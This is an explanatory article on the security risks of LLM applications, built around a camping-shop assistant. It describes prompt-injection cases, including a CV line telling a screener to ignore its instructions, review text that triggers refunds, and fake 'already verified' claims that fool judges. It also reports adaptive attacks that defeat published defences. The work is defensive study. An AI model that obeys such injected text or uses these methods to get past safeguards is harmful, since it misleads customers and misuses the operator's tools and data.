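# Security risks of turning general-purpose language models into task-specific applications

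## What changes when a general-purpose model becomes an application?

A large language model (LLM) is a neural network that continues text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google train these models for general use and sell access to them. An LLM application is software that sends text to such a model and uses the output to do a particular job, such as answering a shop's customers or summarising an employee's email. The application's developer writes instructions, connects data and decides what the software will do with the output, but rarely rebuilds the model. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (Hashemi Natanzi and Tang, 2026) attributes security risk to all of these parts as well as to the trained model.

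For example, a small online shop that sells camping gear might have an assistant that can read product pages and customer reviews, look up orders, and issue refunds of up to $30.

### How a developer assembles the assistant

An LLM carries nothing over from one response to the next, so the application has to send it everything relevant each time. All the text the model receives for one response is called the context. It normally begins with the system prompt, which contains the developer's standing instructions, such as to act as a camping shop's assistant, be polite and stick to the shop's products. In *When AI Meets the Web*, Kaya, Landerer and colleagues (2025) recovered the system prompts of 219 live website chatbots. Of these prompts, 97 percent contained an instruction to turn away questions outside the chatbot's purpose, and about three-quarters were small variations on a ready-made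 template.

Then comes the conversation so far, followed by the customer's newest message. The application attaches a message role to each piece, a label (system, developer, user, assistant or tool) that marks where the text came from. Wei, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Privacy and Security Threat for OpenAI GPTs*, write the simplest case as

$$r = f_\theta(p_s \oplus q)$$

Here $p_s$ is the system prompt, $q$ is the user's query, $\oplus$ joins the two end to end, and $f_\theta$ is the model with trained parameters $\theta$. The response $r$ depends on the whole joined text. Most of what a developer adds later lengthens this text.

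Retrieval adapts a general-purpose model to a task by supplying it with documents. The model has no information about a particular shop's stock, so the application fetches passages relevant to the customer's question and adds them to the context. Software first converts the shop's web pages to plain text, splits the text into passages and stores them in a searchable index. For their experiments with a simulated shop, Kaya and colleagues split 35 product pages into 600-token passages, each overlapping its neighbour by 300 tokens. Some website chatbots skip the search and copy a whole document into the context.

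A tool is a function that the model can ask the application to run, such as an order lookup or a web search. The developer guide OpenAI's *Function calling* breaks the exchange into five steps:

1. The application sends the model the customer's question and a list of available tools.
2. The model returns a tool call, which is text in a fixed format naming a function and its inputs.
3. The application's own code runs the function.
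4. The application sends the result back to the model.
5. The model writes its answer, or requests another call.

The model does not access the order database directly. It produces a request, and ordinary code written by the developer either carries it out or rejects it. The guide's examples of what a tool might do include fetching account details and refunding a lost order.

Fine-tuning trains an existing model further on data for a particular task, which changes $\theta$ itself and leaves the string alone. It is optional, and small developers mostly seem to do without it. Of the 17 website chatbot products that Kaya and colleagues examined, only one relied on fine-tuning alone to take in a site's content.

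### How many of these applications exist

Nobody has a full count. The partial ones measure rather different things.

ChatGPT users can build a "custom GPT" from instructions, uploaded files and connections to outside services, and OpenAI's *Introducing the GPT Store* says this takes no coding skill. The 2025 paper by Wei and colleagues puts the number of custom GPTs at over 3 million. OpenAI gave that figure when it opened its GPT Store, which Axios' *OpenAI debuts its GPT Store for custom chatbots* (2024) covered on 10 January 2024, two months after OpenAI had announced custom GPTs. Because the figure includes every GPT that anyone had made, shared or not, it is better evidence of how easy they have become to build than of how many are in use.

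Kaya and colleagues searched Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, for code left by 17 chatbot plugins, which are add-ons that connect a site to a commercial LLM. They found 10,417 sites with this code in the August 2024 archive and 17,474 in the April 2025 archive. That is growth of 68 percent in eight months, or about 56 percent without two plugins that have no August figure listed and accounted for about 1,180 sites in April. A plugin's code on a page doesn't guarantee a working chatbot. When the researchers visited 200 of the sites, they found a chatbot that answered on 125. But they left out larger commercial services, such as Zendesk and Intercom, so the true number of website chatbots must be much higher. The sites they found included those of local governments, universities and international airports.

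Statistics Canada's *Analysis on artificial intelligence use by businesses in Canada* (2026) has the best official figures for 2026, from a survey of 9,251 businesses. In the spring of 2026, 19.2 percent of businesses reported using AI to produce goods or deliver services, up from 12.2 percent a year earlier. Of those, 28.2 percent had virtual agents or chatbots, up from 24.8 percent. Multiplying these shares gives roughly 5 percent of all Canadian businesses, up from 3 percent a year earlier. The category isn't limited to LLMs, and some of these chatbots may well run on older technology.

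### One question, followed through the shop

Four parties supply text or software to the application: the provider supplies the model, the developer builds the application, the user types to it, and third parties write outside content that it reads. A small shop often shares the developer's role with a plugin company, which writes the software while the shopkeeper fills in its settings page. The same person can hold different roles at different times. For example, a customer who posts a review is a third party when the next customer asks about the product.

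Two older terms from security engineering, attack surface and trust boundary, help describe what follows. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology's *attack surface* defines the term as the set of points where an attacker can try to get into a system, affect it or take data out. A trust boundary separates parts of a system that have different levels of trust. Microsoft's *Perform secure design review and threat modeling* explains that engineers mark these boundaries on their diagrams because a request that crosses one often needs a check on who is asking and what they may do, and data that crosses one may need to be validated or kept out altogether.

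In *Threat Modeling LLM Applications*, the security consultant GTKlondike draws three boundaries. They separate the model from everything outside (users, web pages, emails), from the functions it can call, and from private data. This is one practitioner's early sketch, but it fits the shop well.

Suppose a customer writes that the lantern she bought last week flickers, and asks whether other buyers have had the same problem and whether she can get a partial refund.

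| Text | Who wrote it | Who can change it | Boundary it crosses |
|---|---|---|---|
| System prompt and tool descriptions | The shopkeeper, on the plugin company's template | Anyone with access to the shop's settings page | None of the three, though it leaves the shop for the provider's servers |
| The customer's question | The customer | The customer, freely | Outside to model |
| Earlier messages in the conversation | The customer and the model | The shop, if its server keeps the record; the customer too, if her browser keeps it and the server doesn't check | Outside to model, if it comes from the browser |
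| Product page for the lantern | Shop staff, or the manufacturer | Shop staff | Shop's data to model |
| Two reviews of the lantern | Earlier buyers | Anyone who can post a review | Outside to model, by way of the shop's own index |
| Request to look up the order | The model | Nobody directly, but every author above can influence it | Model to functions |
| The order record | The shop's software, apart from a delivery note that the customer typed | Shop staff, and the customer for her note | Private data to model |
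| Request for a $10 refund | The model | Nobody directly, but every author above can influence it | Model to functions |
| The reply | The model | Nobody directly, but every author above can influence it | Model to outside |

The reviews are the easiest row to get wrong because they come from the shop's own index, through the same search that fetched the product page. A developer who judges text by where it is stored will treat both alike. GTKlondike's scheme classifies text by origin and treats website content as external, so a review still counts as a stranger's text however long it has been in the shop's database. The delivery note poses the same problem on a smaller scale.

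The risk in the lookup row depends largely on whether the model or the application's code supplies the order number. If the model supplies it, it could enter another customer's. OpenAI advises developers not to have the model fill in values that their code already has. In its example, the customer has already picked an order from a menu, so the code should pass the order number to the refund function. OpenAI gives this advice to reduce the model's work, but it also improves security if the menu lists only the customer's own orders, because text in the context then can't redirect the refund to a different order.

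The model's reply crosses a boundary too, which developers may not expect if they are used to conventional software, where they mainly distrust input. GTKlondike argues that they should distrust the model's output as much as the user's input, because users and outside sources can steer that output. For example, a reply might contain code that runs in the customer's browser if the shop's page doesn't display it safely.

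### What each addition exposes

It helps to imagine the shopkeeper building the assistant over several months.

In the first version, the shop's assistant is a chatbot with only a system prompt. An outsider can reach it only through the conversation, and an attacker can get only the system prompt, use of the model's general abilities and some embarrassing sentences to post online. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang point out that the harm from a leaked system prompt depends on its contents. General guidance on tone is of little use to anyone, but leaking a password or a customer's details would be a real breach. The model's abilities are worth something to an attacker because the shop pays for each use. Kaya and colleagues note that criminals have already hijacked LLM services in the cloud and resold access to them, and a public chatbot that will write computer code for any visitor similarly gives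 away use of the model at the shop's expense. Heavy use can also stop the assistant from working. On the 200 sites they visited, Kaya and colleagues found 13 chatbots that had stopped working because the site had used up its OpenAI quota. They don't attribute this to attacks, but an attacker could cause it on purpose. At this stage the damage falls on the shop, and one customer's conversation can't affect another's.

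Once the assistant retrieves reviews, anyone who can post one can put text into the model's context whenever a later customer asks about the product. This allows prompt injection by outsiders, in which text from a less trusted source makes the model act against the intentions of the developer or the user. The review stays in the index until somebody removes it, so the attacker need not be online when a customer asks. The customer may get false advice about the product or a link to a fraudulent site, presented as coming from the shop. Chatbots that draw on reviews are not rare. In a random sample of 100 online shops with working chatbots from the most popular plugin, Kaya and colleagues found 13 whose chatbots gave out details from customer reviews.

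Retrieval can also leak data without any manipulation. If the shopkeeper uploads a folder that includes the supplier's price list, a customer who asks about wholesale prices may receive them. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang warn of this case, in which the model works as intended but the index contains documents that the user should not have been able to reach.

When a model has tools, a bad output can become an action. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang observe that the same string of text can be harmless in an isolated chatbot and dangerous where the model can write to a database. In the shop's application, the model can reach names, addresses and purchases through the order lookup, and money through the refund function. Each tool also gives attackers another way to reach the model, because its results are added to the context. The delivery note enters through the order lookup, and a web search would bring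 in pages that anyone could have written. GTKlondike advises putting access checks in the functions and data stores, since an LLM has no built-in access controls.

Combining these additions can create further risks. An assistant that reads reviews but has no tools can mislead a customer. If it issues refunds but reads no outside text, it is exposed mainly to the customers who talk to it. If one assistant does both, a stranger's review can influence whether the shop issues a refund. Neither feature looks alarming by itself, and a shopkeeper who switches them on in different months may never consider them together.

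Kaya and colleagues found few website chatbots with tools switched on. In April 2025, two months after the most popular plugin introduced tools, they counted 144 such chatbots, while about 7,600 sites carried the plugin. Web search and appointment booking were the most common tools, and 42 chatbots had tools that the site's developer had defined, for jobs such as order tracking. These counts date from soon after the feature's launch, so they are weak evidence of how common tools are at the end of 2026.

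If the shopkeeper then fine-tuned the model on old customer chats, an attacker could also use those chats to manipulate it. Whoever wrote them would have influenced the model's parameters $\theta$, and deleting a review or rewriting the system prompt would not undo that influence.

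## Why can a model not reliably separate instructions from data?

Suppose one of the lantern reviews contains a command to issue a refund. The shop's model receives it in the same sequence of text as the shopkeeper's instructions. If the model acts on it, against the shopkeeper's intentions, the reviewer has carried out a prompt injection. Injection is direct when the user supplies the text, for example when a customer persuades the assistant to ignore its refund rules. It is indirect when the application reads the text in outside content, such as a review, a web page or an email. The user is often the victim of an indirect injection and may never see the text that caused it.

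Jailbreaking targets the provider's own safeguards, such as the model's refusal to help make weapons, and doesn't require an application. An injected request, by contrast, can be harmless in itself. Zverev, Abdelnabi and colleagues (2024), in *Can LLMs Separate Instructions from Data?*, give the example of a simulated email assistant told only to summarise some messages. One message, from a colleague, asked for a quick confirmation, and the model sent it. The colleague wasn't attacking anything, and the model should have ignored the request only because it came from a message rather than from the user. Training a model to refuse harmful requests doesn't prevent this kind of error.

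The term "prompt injection" dates from 2022, and the software developer Simon Willison used it in writing about the problem that September. The name suggests a comparison with SQL injection, an older website weakness that security engineers know how to fix.

### The comparison with databases

SQL is a language for giving commands to databases. A carelessly written website pastes a visitor's input into a command, and the database parses the whole string, so any SQL in the input can become part of the command. The Record's *UK intelligence warns AI 'prompt injection' attacks might never go away* lists Sony Pictures, LinkedIn and the Indian government among the victims of SQL injection in the 2010s.

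The remedy is a parameterised query. The developer writes the command in advance with a blank for the input, and the database takes the command's structure from that text alone. The database then treats whatever a customer types into the shop's search box only as something to look up.

*Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, published by the UK's National Cyber Security Centre in December 2025, argues that LLMs have no mechanism for separating instructions from data. Its example is a recruiter's application that sends a model an instruction to score a CV against the job's requirements, followed by the CV itself. The candidate has hidden a line in the CV telling the model to ignore its instructions and approve the candidate for interview.

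The developer distinguishes the recruiter's instruction from the CV, but the application joins them into a single sequence of tokens. The model predicts each next token from the ones before it. No earlier step determines which tokens count as commands, so the hidden line in the CV can influence the prediction just as the recruiter's instruction does. Developers can mark the CV as data, scan it for suspicious phrases or use a model trained to prioritise the recruiter's instruction. In David C's view, all of these measures add a distinction that the technology doesn't inherently make.

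### The confused deputy

David C thinks a better comparison is the confused deputy, a term from security engineering for a privileged program that someone without its privileges can manipulate into using them on their behalf. The shop's assistant can issue refunds, but a reviewer can't. If a review gets the assistant to issue one, the reviewer has in effect used the assistant's privilege.

In conventional software, a developer can usually fix a confused deputy by making the program check whose request it is carrying out, which requires a reliable record of who asked. In the shop, the refund request comes from the model, and anyone whose text was in the context may have influenced that request. David C therefore calls LLMs "inherently confusable" and advises developers to limit what a deceived model can do.

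At one point he argues that the risk "can't be mitigated", but elsewhere he writes only that prompt injection may never be fully mitigated in the way that SQL injection can be. The weaker claim is easier to defend. The fact that a model predicts the next token doesn't by itself show that it can't separate instructions from data, because its input also includes the message roles. A next-token predictor could in principle learn to take information from text labelled as tool output and never act on commands in it. Researchers can test whether training produces such a model.

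### How well models keep them apart

Zverev and colleagues built the standard test, a set of 9,160 cases called SEP. Each case has a task, some data, and a harmless extra instruction called a probe. For example, the task is to classify the sentiment of a passage about a product launch, and the probe asks what a group of crows is called. If "murder" appears in the answer, the model has almost certainly carried out the probe. The researchers run each case twice, with the probe placed among the instructions and then in the data. The separation score is

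$$\widehat{\mathrm{sep}} = \frac{\text{cases where the word appears only when the probe is an instruction}}{\text{cases where the word appears when the probe is an instruction}}$$

A model that always ignored instructions in the data would score 100 percent. The nine models in the study, all from 2024 or earlier, scored between 13.3 and 73.2 percent. Greater capability didn't help. GPT-4 scored 20.8 percent, while the older GPT-3.5 scored 56.6 percent. The researchers suspect that weaker models often ignore the instruction in the data because they can't manage two tasks at once.

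These first scores somewhat understate the models' ability to separate instructions from data, because the test put the data in the user's message and providers train models to do what users ask. When the researchers added a prompt saying which part was data, GPT-4's score rose to 95.3 percent, though it still carried out hundreds of probes and had helped write the test cases. Fine-tuning raised the average for the seven open models from 37.5 to 95.5 percent, but it also reduced how often they followed the probe when they should have, from 68 to 50 percent of cases.

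More recently, in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) wrapped identical web passages in different role labels and trained a simple classifier to recognise the label from the model's internal activity. They then applied the classifier to a short conversation about gardening. With the correct labels, it gave the model's own reasoning an average 85 percent probability of being reasoning. The average was 83 percent with every label removed and 85 percent with the entire conversation relabelled as the user's words. The style of the text had far more effect than the label. In 1,000 attempts to make an agent leak data, the attack succeeded 2 percent of the time where the model's confusion of roles was lowest and 70 percent where it was highest.

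This is probably the best available explanation of why labels fail, and it supports David C's conclusion better than the point about next tokens does. The model does receive the labels, but they are one of several cues about who is speaking, and an attacker controls most of the others.

Current models do much better than those of 2024, but none is perfect. *IH-Benchmark* (McCauley, Kan and Martin, 2026) tested 32 model configurations on conflicts between more and less trusted instructions. The best configuration followed the more trusted one 97.8 percent of the time.

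### Building the separation in

If the problem is that instructions and data share one channel, an obvious response is to separate them. *StruQ* (2024) introduced "structured queries", in which a front end formats the developer's prompt and the outside data as separate parts, and further training teaches the model to follow only the prompt. The resulting models resisted a wide class of injections written by people. They also became more resistant to text that an algorithm had optimised to fool them, but weren't secure against it.

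Later defences of this kind use message roles. *SecPO* (2026) gives untrusted data its own role and assumes that nothing inside the data can close that role and open a trusted one. The format is close to a parameterised query, since the application's code decides where the data begins and ends. But *SecPO* acknowledges that an attacker can still imitate the look of a boundary, and the model may mistake the imitation for a real one, which a database parser can't do.

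Another group of researchers has changed the network itself. A model begins by converting each token into a list of numbers, its embedding, and a given word normally gets the same embedding in a system prompt as in a review. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Instructional Segment Embedding*, point out that with ordinary labels only a few tokens carry any information about roles, which may fade over a long document. They add a learned vector for the role to every token:

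$$e_m = e_m^{\text{token}} + e_{h_m}^{\text{segment}}$$

Here $h_m$ is the role of token $m$, which can be system, user, data or model output. The change raised average robustness by up to 15.75 percentage points on one benchmark and 18.68 on another.

*ASIDE* (Zverev, Kortukov et al., 2025) rotates the embedding of every data token by 90 degrees and leaves instruction tokens unchanged. Across several open models, this raised SEP scores by 12.3 to 44.1 points over a standard design, while segment embeddings brought no consistent gain. Average attack success fell from 14.7 to 4.9 percent on one set of indirect injections, but only from 45 to 36 percent on a harder set.

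In one of the models they tested, a simple classifier could tell instruction tokens from data tokens perfectly from the first layer onward. Some injections still worked even though this model had the information that the standard design lacks, so evidently having information about where text came from doesn't stop a model from acting on it.

The 2026 designs therefore modify attention, the operation by which a model weighs other tokens as it processes each one. In *Origin Is All You Need*, Zhang, Huang and Gu (2026) label every token with its origin and add a learned bias that makes the model attend less to outside content as it generates output. They report near-zero attack success on four datasets, with usefulness close to the original model's.

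Shilov, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Heads of Security*, keep the model's existing parameters and add adjustable gates. A model has many attention heads, each of which does its own weighing. When a head processes token $n$, the weight it gives to token $j$ becomes

$$\tilde a_j \propto \sigma(g_{c_n,c_j})\,\exp\!\left(\frac{q \cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d}}\right)$$

The exponential is the usual measure of relevance, where $q$ and $k_j$ are vectors computed from the two tokens and $d$ is their dimension. The new factor $\sigma(g)$ is a number between 0 and 1 that depends on the tokens' trust classes, $c_n$ and $c_j$. Training can lower this factor for heads that pick up instructions and leave it high for others, such as heads that copy facts. In a 70-billion-parameter model, this takes 46,080 trained numbers.

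Their tests also show how much the choice of attack matters. A fixed set of injections never succeeded against OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-20B, even without a defence, but attacks by a second model that had learned by trial and error succeeded up to 97 percent of the time. SecAlign, a leading defence based on fine-tuning, lowered that to 85 percent, while the gates lowered it to 10 percent. On Llama-3.3-70B, the gates lowered it from 99 percent to 1 percent. An attacker with full access to the model's internals could still get through, using roughly three times as much computation. Scores from fixed attacks, including most of those for ASIDE, may therefore overstate how well a defence works. When the researchers gave ASIDE tools, it completed only 10 percent of tasks on a standard test of tool-using assistants.

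### Could any model do it?

*On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models* (Pant, Lohani and Kumar, 2026) offers a proof that perfect prevention is impossible in a broad class of models. Perfect prevention here requires that a model's controlled decisions, such as whether to call a tool, never change because of irrelevant differences in how the untrusted text is encoded.

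The proof starts from the difficulty of recovering where text came from. If an observer sees one internal representation and must guess whether its source was trusted, with both equally likely beforehand, the lowest achievable error rate is

$$P_e^{*} = \tfrac{1}{2}\,(1 - \mathrm{TV})$$

TV, the total variation distance, is 1 when the representations of trusted and untrusted text never overlap and 0 when they are distributed identically. Any overlap means some error in telling the two apart. Pant and colleagues show that attention brings untrusted text into the computations behind the model's decisions. They also argue that a finite amount of training can't certify correct behaviour for all the endless ways to encode the same content.

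The strength of this argument depends on its assumptions. Overlap is certain for raw embeddings, since "help" has the same embedding wherever it appears. Pant and colleagues assume that overlap persists in the later layers, where the model could have used the role labels. The last step is more convincing, but it only rules out a guarantee that the model never fails, so failures could still be extremely rare.

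The theorem also doesn't cover models that process trusted and untrusted text in separate encoders, models whose architecture blocks attention from untrusted text to the parts that make decisions, or applications in which ordinary software outside the model authorises each action. It still seems to apply to models with the gates in *Heads of Security*, because $\sigma(g)$ can get close to 0 but never reaches it. Closing the gates completely would have a drawback, because an assistant that summarises reviews has to let the reviews affect what it writes, and the same stream of output may contain its tool calls.

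The evidence strongly supports the claim that no current general-purpose model enforces the separation between instructions and data, but not that no model could. Zverev and colleagues acknowledge that experiments can't prove impossibility, and *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) lists as an open question whether anyone can build a practical LLM that provably keeps the two apart. David C's "may never" is about the strongest claim anyone can currently justify.

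Separating instructions from data would also solve only part of the problem, as his own example illustrates. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Real-World Prompt Injection Attacks in LLM-based Resume Screening*, searched 196,682 real CVs held by the recruitment company hireEZ. Their detector, which they estimate is right about 86 percent of the time when it flags a CV, found hidden text meant to sway the screening in about 1 percent of them. More than 90 percent of those CVs contained no hidden instructions, only hidden lists of skills or invented experience, a trick some candidates were already using in 2019, before LLM screening was common. A model that treated every CV strictly as data would still read those skills and might well score the candidate higher. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* raises the same concern about tools, whose inputs can carry an attacker's false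 data even when the model has followed only its user's instructions. In the shop, a review that contained no commands but falsely reported that the manufacturer had recalled the lantern could lead the assistant to offer a refund.

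## How reliably do models rank developer, user and outside instructions?

No current model fully separates instructions from data, so providers train their models to rank the sources of text and follow the higher-ranked source when instructions conflict. They call this ranking the instruction hierarchy. If a model always followed it, the camping shop's assistant would keep to its $30 refund limit however cleverly a customer argued.

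Eric Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI proposed the hierarchy in 2024 with three levels: system messages from the model's provider, then the user's messages, then the results of tools. OpenAI later added a level for developers, and *IH-Challenge* (Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues, 2026) gives the current order as system, developer, user, tool. The shopkeeper's system prompt belongs at the developer level, since OpenAI keeps the top level for its own rules. Much of the research, though, merges the top two levels and uses "system" for instructions that a developer would write.

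### The rule, applied to the shop

Guo and colleagues, who work at OpenAI, state the rule formally. Number the sources from the highest priority down, and write $A_i$ for the responses that source $i$ would accept. $R_0$ contains every response the model could give, and $R_i$ is what remains permitted after source $i$ has had its turn:

$$R_i = \begin{cases} R_{i-1} \cap A_i & \text{if the two sets share at least one response} \\ R_{i-1} & \text{if they share none} \end{cases}$$

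Each source in turn narrows the set of permitted responses. If a source's instructions would leave no permitted response, the model skips them and moves on to the next source.

Suppose a customer asks for an answer in French and a $50 refund on her lantern. The assistant looks up two reviews that both contain instructions, and the application passes the reviews to the model as tool results.

| Source | Instruction | What the rule does with it |
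|---|---|---|
| System (provider) | Don't reveal other people's personal details | Applies it |
| Developer (shopkeeper) | Discuss only camping gear, and refund at most $30 | Applies it |
| User (customer) | Answer in French | Applies it |
| User (customer) | Refund $50 | Skips it, because every permitted response refunds $30 or less |
| Tool (first review) | Give out the last buyer's address | Skips it, because the provider's instruction rules it out |
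| Tool (second review) | Recommend the most expensive lantern | Applies it, because nothing above forbids it |

The table departs slightly from the formula by treating the customer's two requests separately. Taken literally, the formula gives each role a single set of acceptable responses, so the demand for $50 would make the assistant ignore the request for French too. Guo and colleagues probably intend the table's reading, since they write that the model ignores only conflicting instructions.

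The last row is a bigger problem because tool text, though ranked last under this rule, still has some authority. The assistant will therefore follow any instruction in a review that nobody higher up has forbidden. OpenAI's Model Spec, its published description of how its models should behave, is stricter and gives tool messages "no authority", as Gros and Gleave (2026) note in *Evaluating using Mock Tool Calls to Quarantine Untrusted Prompt Inputs*. Under that policy the assistant would read both reviews purely as information about the lantern. McCauley and colleagues apply the stricter policy in IH-Benchmark, where a model can fail by obeying an instruction in a tool result even if it also completes the user's task.

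### Training a model to follow it

The tasks in the IH-Challenge dataset are deliberately easy, because a wrong answer on a hard task might only show that the model couldn't do it. Each task has a high-priority instruction (such as never writing a certain word or always answering in a certain format), a blank for a lower-priority message, and a short program that checks whether the response obeyed the high-priority instruction. Guo and colleagues use a program rather than an LLM judge because a model in training can learn to exploit the judge's mistakes.

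During training, a second model with its safeguards removed fills in the blank. It drafts a message, tests whether the attack works on the current version of the trained model, and revises the draft until it runs out of tries. The trained model then answers the final message several times, the program scores the answers, and reinforcement learning makes the passing ones more likely. The attacking model never changes, but its messages get harder to resist because it tests them on a model that keeps improving.

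A model could do well at this by refusing anything that mentions a password. To prevent that, Guo and colleagues included harmless requests that look forbidden and counted refusing them as failure. Leaving these requests out raised average robustness slightly, from 94.1 to 95.7 percent, but lowered the score for avoiding needless refusals from 95.0 to 83.1 percent and helpfulness on safety tests from 77.3 to 61.3. Few shops would accept that many more needless refusals for a small gain in robustness, since most customers aren't attacking the model.

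Training GPT-5-Mini, one of OpenAI's smaller models, on the dataset raised its average robustness over 16 benchmarks from 84.1 to 94.1 percent. Robustness is the share of conflicts in which the response satisfied the higher-priority instruction. In one of OpenAI's own sets of conversations, it rose from 83 to 95 percent for conflicts between developer and user, which matter most to the shopkeeper, and stayed at 86 percent for conflicts between system and developer. The training also made written safety rules more effective. With such rules in the system message, the rate of unsafe behaviour fell from 6.6 to 0.7 percent.

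The model's performance declined slightly, mainly in conversation. Its scores in science and mathematics hardly changed, but its win rate in chat against OpenAI's older o1 dropped from 71 to 66 percent, and a measure of user preference dropped from 46 to 40.

Most of these benchmarks use fixed attacks. Guo and colleagues also paid 127 people to attack the models, and these attackers could revise their approach after each failure. Successful attackers shared a bounty, usually $510, for each combination of model and task type. GPT-5-Mini resisted the attacks on 63.8 percent of tasks before the training and 88.2 percent after it. The real improvement is somewhat larger, because attackers averaged 52 attempts per task against the trained model and only 33 against the original.

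### How much models differ

GPT-5-Mini is one model, tested by the company that made it. McCauley and colleagues at the security company HiddenLayer compared 32 model configurations on the 2,688 scenarios of IH-Benchmark. Of these, 2,323 contain a conflict, either between a system instruction and the user or between the user's task and text in a tool result. Models passed about 97 percent of the 365 controls, which have no conflict, so their failures on the other scenarios come mostly from the conflict and not from inability to do the task. In some scenarios, set in a simulated shop, the assistant has to open a product description that contains the injected instruction.

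Overall compliance ranged from 32.9 to 97.8 percent. These are some of the scores behind that range:

| Model | System instruction over user (%) | User's task over tool text (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 (OpenAI) | 98.3 | 97.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (Anthropic) | 93.1 | 100.0 |
| Grok 4.20 (xAI) | 92.7 | 61.2 |
| Nova 2 Lite (Amazon) | 77.7 | 32.6 |
| Qwen 3 235B (Alibaba) | 60.4 | 5.4 |
| Mean of all 32 | 84.6 | 69.6 |

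A shopkeeper who tested Grok 4.20 by arguing with it would get a misleading impression of how it handles reviews. Models with published weights, which developers can run on their own machines, averaged 55.5 percent against tool text, compared with 79.3 percent for closed models.

Within these averages, results varied widely by kind of instruction. Models usually stayed on permitted topics when users tried to steer them away (93.8 percent), so the shopkeeper's rule about camping gear would probably hold fairly well. They were much less reliable at obeying a ban on using any tools (53.2 percent). When tool text told them to close other customers' support tickets, they refused in 94.0 percent of cases, but when it told them to misreport what they had read, they resisted in only 45.4 percent. In the shop, a malicious review might therefore be less likely to trigger a drastic action than to distort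 what the assistant tells customers about the lantern.

Models could pass these tests by refusing to do anything, but McCauley and colleagues checked 10,000 passes from the tool scenarios and found that the model had fully completed the user's task in 79 percent and substantially completed it in another 17 percent.

Developers can improve these scores by writing a firmer system prompt, but the gain depends on the model. When the system prompt included wording against attempts to override its rule, average compliance with the rule when users tried to override it rose from 78.3 to 93.2 percent. A detailed warning about injections in tool text raised average compliance in the tests of those injections from 63.4 to 76.2 percent. Without the warning, Grok 4.20 and Nova 2 Lite scored almost the same, at 31.0 and 31.6 percent. With it, Grok rose to 88.9 percent and Nova only to 35.2 percent, a difference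 that a developer could not have predicted from their starting scores.

Older open models rarely follow the hierarchy. In *Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time*, Zeng, Lee and colleagues (2026) gave three models from the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families a system instruction and a user instruction that no response could satisfy together. The models followed the system instruction in between 4 and 18 percent of cases, and the 70-billion-parameter model did little better than those a tenth of its size. Telling the models that they must always follow the system instruction raised the best result to only 32 percent. Zeng and colleagues also cite *Control Illusion*, an earlier benchmark in which claims of social authority (a chief executive's wishes, for example) influenced models more than message roles did. This fits Ye and colleagues' finding that a model infers who is speaking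 largely from the style of the text.

### When models trust tool text too much

The tool and user scenarios in IH-Benchmark contain different instructions, so the lower average for tool text doesn't prove that models trust tools more than users. Gros and Gleave, of the research group FAR.AI, ran a more controlled comparison by moving the same untrusted text from one role to another.

Researchers studied models acting as judges, for instance grading an answer to a maths problem, where whoever submits the answer wants it to pass. In some arrangements, the answer appeared in the user's message. In others, the researchers put it in the result of a made-up tool call, the least trusted role available, which they expected to protect the judge. For each arrangement, three other models searched for text that would get a favourable verdict whatever the question, with the same number of tries each time.

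Putting the answer in a tool result raised the attackers' success rate in 29 of 60 comparisons, lowered it in one and made no clear difference in the other 30. In the most striking case, with GPT-5.4 grading maths, attacks succeeded 2 percent of the time when the answer was in the user's message and the system prompt contained a warning not to trust it. They succeeded 63 percent of the time when the answer was in a tool result and both the system prompt and the tool's description contained warnings.

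Gros and Gleave suspect that this comes from training, where tools are often a source of truth. Many of the successful texts claimed that the answer had already been checked and found correct. A judge that accepts such a claim may be relying on false data, as with the false recall notice, so a stricter ranking of instructions wouldn't necessarily help.

The tool role is supposed to have the least authority, but using it did not reliably protect any of the seven models. This is not enough to conclude that developers should keep reviews out of that role, because the study tested judges rather than assistants, used fake tool calls, and found only a small effect for most models when the judge had to choose between two answers.

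### Attackers who adapt

IH-Benchmark tests every model with the same injections, whereas a real attacker who fails can try something else. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) attacked 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection, adapting their methods to each one. They used automated methods, including models trained by reinforcement learning to find weaknesses, and held a competition with more than 500 human participants. Most of the defences had near-zero attack success in their original papers, but the adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90 percent of the time against most of them. None of the 12, which included the structured-query design StruQ, withstood the attacks.

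Two of the defences are simple enough for a non-expert to add to a prompt. One marks the trusted text with special symbols, and the other repeats the user's request after the untrusted text. On a standard test of tool-using assistants, the test's fixed attacks succeeded as little as 1 percent of the time against these defences. An automated search for attacks succeeded more than 95 percent of the time against both.

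Nasr and colleagues deliberately gave their attackers plenty of computing power, because they wanted to know whether anyone could break a defence, not how much it would cost. Someone seeking a $30 refund is unlikely to rent a cluster of processors, so the 95 percent figure doesn't predict the shop's losses. But an attacker doesn't need a cluster, since the human participants found 265 successful attacks against the first of these defences and 178 against the second.

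Guo and colleagues tested their own model in a similar way, by training an attacking model against the improved GPT-5-Mini, whose parameters they froze. The attacks rarely worked at first but succeeded more often as training went on. Their success rate rose more slowly when a second model checked each response for violations. This monitor also cut the share of tasks the human attackers won from 11.7 to 7.1 percent. Add-on safeguards like this had helped the improved model little against fixed attacks and had sometimes made it worse, so a fixed test can underestimate a defence as well as overestimate it.

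### What providers report

Providers publish the results of prompt injection tests in system cards, the reports on capability and safety that accompany new models. OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026) acknowledges that the company's latest models score near the maximum on common robustness tests, which is one reason OpenAI trained its own automated attacker.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026), an update to its safety results from October, covers prompt injection. *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026) reports that GPT-6 Sol was 99.99 percent robust to direct injection and 97.13 percent robust to indirect injection. That amounts to one failure in 10,000 cases when the injection comes from the user and about one in 35 when it comes from outside content. IH-Benchmark found a difference in the same direction.

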